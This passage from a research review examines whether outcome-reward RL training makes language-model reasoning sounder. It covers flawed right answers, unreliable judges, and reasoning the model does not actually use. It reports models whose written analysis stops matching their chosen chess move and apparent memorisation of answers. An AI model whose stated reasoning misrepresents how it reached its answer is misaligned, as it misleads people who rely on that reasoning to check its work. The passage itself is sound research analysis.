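Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training themselves and tracked how the reasoning changed. Among right answers to the training problems, the average share with sound reasoning rose from the start and kept rising, both for easy problems and for hard ones that the base model had failed in all 64 attempts. On AIME 2024, sound solutions became noticeably more common within 20 rounds of training. But progress was slow, and on the hard problems accuracy rose faster than the share of right answers with sound reasoning.

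### The share of right answers that are sound

CoT-Pass@K can rise simply because the model gets more answers right. Whether a right answer has become a better sign of sound reasoning depends on the share of right answers that are sound. Let p again be the share of chains that are sound, α the success rate of sound chains and β that of flawed ones. Then

sound share of right answers = pα / (pα + (1 − p)β)

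Dividing the sound right answers by the flawed ones gives a simpler form:

sound right answers / flawed right answers = [p / (1 − p)] × [α / β]

If this ratio stays constant while sound chains become more common, α/β must be falling, which means the success rate of flawed chains is rising relative to that of sound chains.

The earlier two-step example shows how this can happen. There, outcome training multiplied the probability of every right response by 1.6 and that of every wrong one by about 0.267. Treating a solution as sound if its first step is sound gives these figures:

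| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sound first step (p) | 50% | 67% |
| Success after the sound step (α) | 80% | 96% |
| Success after the flawed step (β) | 30% | 72% |
| Right answers with a sound first step | 73% | 73% |

The model takes the sound step more often, but it has also become much better at reaching the right answer after the flawed one, and the two changes cancel.

We should expect the sound share of right answers to stay constant if training makes all right responses to a problem more likely by the same factor, since they all earn the same reward. The share rises if sound solutions benefit more than flawed ones from what the model learns elsewhere. It also rises if training changes only the choice of first step. In the original example, one such update raised the sound step's probability to 56%, which would bring the share to about 77%. The share falls when a flawed route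 succeeds more often than the sound one, as when the model recalls the answer.

In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five unfamiliar kinds of logic problem and game, using the same judge model as Wen and colleagues. Outcome training raised accuracy from 36.0% to 44.2%, and the share of attempts with both a right answer and sound reasoning from 15.3% to 18.8%. About 42.5% of right answers therefore had sound reasoning both before and after training.

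If every sound chain led to the right answer, β rose from 24% to 31%. Wen and colleagues had expected it to fall as training removed false associations.

The same experiment reproduced the pattern that Wen and colleagues take as evidence of better reasoning. With 128 attempts, the outcome-trained model scored lower than the original on ordinary pass@K (87.6% against 89.5%) but higher on the stricter CoT-Pass@K (52.0% against 50.5%). CoT-Pass@K can therefore rise without correct answers becoming better evidence of sound reasoning.

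Whether reasoning appears to become sounder can also depend on how results are averaged. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 80% to 90% on an easy problem and from 10% to 60% on a hard one. The share of right answers reached by sound reasoning rises from 90% to 92% on the easy problem and from 40% to 50% on the hard one. The average of these shares rises from 65% to 71%. But if we pool all the right answers, the sound share falls from 84% to 75%, because many more of them now come from the hard problem. Wen and colleagues average over problems, which avoids this effect but gives a problem with one right answer as much weight as a problem with many.

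### Flawed solutions that kept their share

*FAPO* describes a training run in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy steadily improved, but the share of its right answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%, as judged by Qwen3-32B.

The researchers had expected flaws to become less common. Among a model's right answers, flawed solutions were most common on problems it rarely solved. They took this to mean that a model first reaches an answer by flawed reasoning and later learns a sound solution. The combined share may have stayed at 30% because the model kept solving new, harder problems, where flaws are common. Or the flawed solutions to each problem may never have gone away.

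The researchers then gave right answers reached through flawed reasoning the same reward as wrong answers. The model improved more slowly at first but eventually reached clearly higher accuracy on AIME 2024. That test scores only final answers, so a lenient judge of reasoning can't explain the gain. The result suggests that rewarding flawed solutions had taught the model habits that work less well on new problems.

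The method they finally adopted gives +1 to a sound right answer, 0 to a flawed right answer and −1 to a wrong one. Under GRPO, the effect of the middle reward changes during training:

| Stage | Sound right | Flawed right | Wrong | Advantage of a flawed right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 20% | 60% | +0.5 |
| Late | 60% | 20% | 20% | −0.5 |

While wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, the average reward is negative, so training still reinforces right answers reached through flawed reasoning. Once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers, training starts to discourage these flawed solutions. With this method, the share of flawed solutions fell, and accuracy improved on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

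### Problems on which the reasoning did not improve

Reasoning can improve on some problems but not others in the same training run. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. In three small models, 17% to 30% of these problems stayed below that rate after training, even though the model had sometimes reached the right answer and been rewarded for it.

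GPT-5-mini rated the reasoning in correct answers from 0 to 5. For hard problems that the half-billion-parameter model learned to solve, the ratings rose substantially early in training. For hard problems it didn't learn to solve, the ratings started lower and mostly stayed low. In one example, the model had to find the volume of a three-dimensional region. It described the region as a square, gave some corners negative coordinates that the problem ruled out, calculated an area of 256, and multiplied it by 1/8 without explanation to get the correct answer, 32.

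The gap remained when Chen, He and Zhao rewarded more right answers. They made sure that each of these problems had one right response among the eight in each update, reusing old responses when necessary. Larger groups and imitation of correct solutions from another model did not close the gap either. The updates from right answers to these problems pointed in different directions from the updates for other problems, so progress on the others helped little.

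These results are evidence against the idea that outcome training will eventually repair the reasoning on every problem, but they don't show flawed reasoning becoming dominant either. The flawed solutions seem to have reached correct answers by luck, and training did not turn them into a reliable method, as one would expect if training credits reasoning according to its chance of success. When training went on for longer, the reward on some of these problems suddenly jumped while performance on separate test problems fell, which looks more like memorizing answers.

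### When the answer does not depend on the reasoning

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) asked whether models use the reasoning they write and defined two measures.

*Causal importance of reasoning* compares how likely the model is to give its answer after reading all its reasoning with how likely it is after reading only the first k tokens. The score averages the difference over every cut-off point:

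CIR = average over k of JS(pₖ, p_full)

Here pₖ and p_full are the two probabilities of the answer, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The score is 0 if the model is just as sure of its answer before it starts reasoning and cutting the text short anywhere makes no difference.

*Sufficiency of reasoning* uses a second model. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and ask this model for an answer twice, once with the original question and once without it. The score is 1 if both answers agree and 0 if they don't.

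In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of problems that a program can check. The reasoning's causal importance fell on 19 tasks and its sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both scores ended up low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well as training it to reason first, so the model probably did not need the reasoning.

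Neither measure tests whether reasoning is sound. In the cube problem, response B adds the lengths to get 6 and then subtracts 2. The addition is flawed, but causal importance can still be high if the answer depends on that 6, and sufficiency can still be 1 because another model could finish the subtraction without seeing the question. Conversely, a model that recalls the answer and then writes a valid proof will have low causal importance.

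In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) used programs rather than judge models to check specific claims. They first taught two 8-billion-parameter models to analyze chess positions in a fixed format: list some moves, estimate the chance of winning after each, and choose one. Outcome training then rewarded only the quality of the chosen move.

| Chess model | | Before outcome training | After |
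|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Best move found | 21% | 53% |
| | Choice matches its own analysis | 96% | 72% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Best move found | 22% | 54% |
| | Choice matches its own analysis | 98% | 31% |

Both models became much better at finding the best move, but their written analysis explained their choice of move less well. Their estimates of the chance of winning also became less accurate.

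On GSM8K, outcome training raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%. The share of responses whose final answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. If both rates cover all responses, at least 14% of responses after training had a correct final answer that did not match the conclusion of their reasoning. The share of correct calculations rose slightly, from 63.8% to 65.8%, although Kim and colleagues write in their abstract that it got worse. This measure covers only arithmetic, so "1 + 2 + 3 = 6" in response B would also count as correct.

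Adding rewards for the checked claims raised the share of correct calculations to 90.5% and the share of matching conclusions to 88.9%, while accuracy was 76.3%. The model could therefore write better reasoning without losing accuracy, but the outcome reward alone had not led it to do so.

### How much depends on the judge

Most of these results depend on a judge that can recognize flawed reasoning behind a right answer. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability by introducing flaws into correct solutions without changing the answer, for example by removing an essential step or shuffling the steps. It also used circular arguments written by another model.

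Nine reasoning models recognized between 25% and 83% of these solutions as flawed, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. People scored 74.5%. Models often solved the problem themselves, found that the answers matched, and then overlooked or excused the flaw. Some of the artificial flaws, such as shuffled steps, may be rare in ordinary solutions, so a judge's error rate in a training study could be quite different.

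Let S be the true sound share of right answers, a the rate at which the judge accepts sound solutions, and f the rate at which it accepts flawed ones. The measured share is then

aS + f(1 − S)

If a judge accepts 95% of sound solutions and 40% of flawed ones, a rise in the true share of sound solutions from 50% to 70% is measured as a rise from 67.5% to 78.5%. Constant error rates like these shrink a real change but don't create one. However, the error rates can also change as the model's style does. Suppose the true share stays at 60% and the judge still accepts 95% of sound solutions, but its acceptance of flawed ones rises from 30% to 50% because they have become more polished. The measured share would then rise from 69% to 77%.

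Judges can also be too strict. *FAPO* found that many models flagged trivial faults such as unsimplified fractions. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) counted a right answer as flawed if its reasoning scored below 0.8 on the paper's scale, and 44% to 63% of right answers to GSM8K problems from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did. Uesato and colleagues' annotators found wrong steps in 11% to 20% of right answers on the same benchmark when no scorer was used. The studies used different models and standards, so we can learn little by comparing their rates.

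Measurements of whether reasoning became sounder can be fragile. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with outcome rewards and had GPT-4o look for errors in its steps. They call a solution *coherent* if its answer is right and GPT-4o detects no errors in its steps, and they stress that a coherent solution need not be a valid argument. On problems that only the trained model solved, about 85% of its solutions were coherent, compared with 0% for the original model. The original model had to score 0% there because it got none of those answers right.

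A better comparison uses problems that both models solved. The trained model was more often coherent on those too, with scores of up to 96%. But GPT-4o classified only 57.8% of a set of human-labeled solutions correctly. Half of those solutions had no errors, so a judge that always reported "no error" would have scored 50%.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared different rewards for the same small model on the same benchmark. Their process reward measured the fraction of steps that matched calculations in a reference solution. They checked the validity of the reasoning on 45 questions:

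| Reward | Accuracy on the full test | Valid reasoning on 45 questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 33.1% | 56% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |

The process reward alone produced the highest accuracy and the least valid reasoning, which contradicts the paper's abstract. The model wrote long, self-contradictory chains, so matching individual calculations did not ensure that the calculations fitted together. The drop from 56% to 40% under outcome rewards is weak evidence that outcome training made the reasoning worse, because the drop is only about one and a half times its standard error and Palandye and colleagues ran the original model in a direct-answer setting.

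### Why the runs disagree

The before-and-after comparisons differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| Study | Starting model | Problems | Judge | Change with outcome training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | 70B, after imitating people's solutions | Grade-school | People | Sound share 88.6% → 87.9% |
| Wen and colleagues | 32B base model | Mathematics training set | 8B reasoning model | Sound share rises |
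| *FAPO* | 7B mathematics model | Mathematics training set | 32B reasoning model | Sound share stays near 70% |
| *CRoS* | 4B instruction-trained model | Unfamiliar puzzles | 8B reasoning model | Sound share stays near 42.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | 0.6B, after imitating a fixed format | Grade-school | Program | Matching conclusions 82% → 62% |

The conflict between Wen and colleagues' results and those of *FAPO* is the most puzzling, because both studies used DAPO's training problems and similar algorithms. One possible reason is the starting model. A general base model often leaves out steps, and Wen and colleagues count incomplete reasoning as flawed, so learning to write full solutions would raise the share of solutions they count as sound. A model that has had extensive mathematical training, or has already learned to imitate good solutions, has less to gain from this. This would also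 fit Uesato and colleagues' finding that their imitation-trained model did not improve, but none of these experiments changed only the starting model.

Flawed solutions remained in both runs. Wen and colleagues' model produced them even on training problems it had learned to answer correctly almost every time. GRPO does little to correct the flaws on such problems, because a group in which every answer is right produces no update. Longer training can improve these solutions only through what the model learns on other problems.

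Whether reasoning becomes sounder also depends on the task. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues saw both their measures improve on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, but many of their other tasks did not require written reasoning. When a model doesn't need its written reasoning to answer correctly, rewarding correct answers does little to make that reasoning sound.

A training run that improves accuracy only slightly is also a weak test of whether reasoning became sounder. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of outcome training. They planted arithmetic errors in its solutions and tested how well a simple classifier could detect them from the model's internal activity. Detection stayed about equally good throughout, but accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%. The study also measured whether errors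 could be detected in the model's activity, not how often the model made them.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns model size. The 2026 training experiments in *CRoS* and those by Kim, Yu, Chen, Palandye and their colleagues used models with at most 12 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues tested much stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, but only as judges, and did not track how their reasoning changed during training. Larger models make fewer mistakes after a sound step, which should make it less likely that flawed steps succeed more often than sound ones. But larger models may also remember more answers and recover from more errors, which would help flawed steps succeed.
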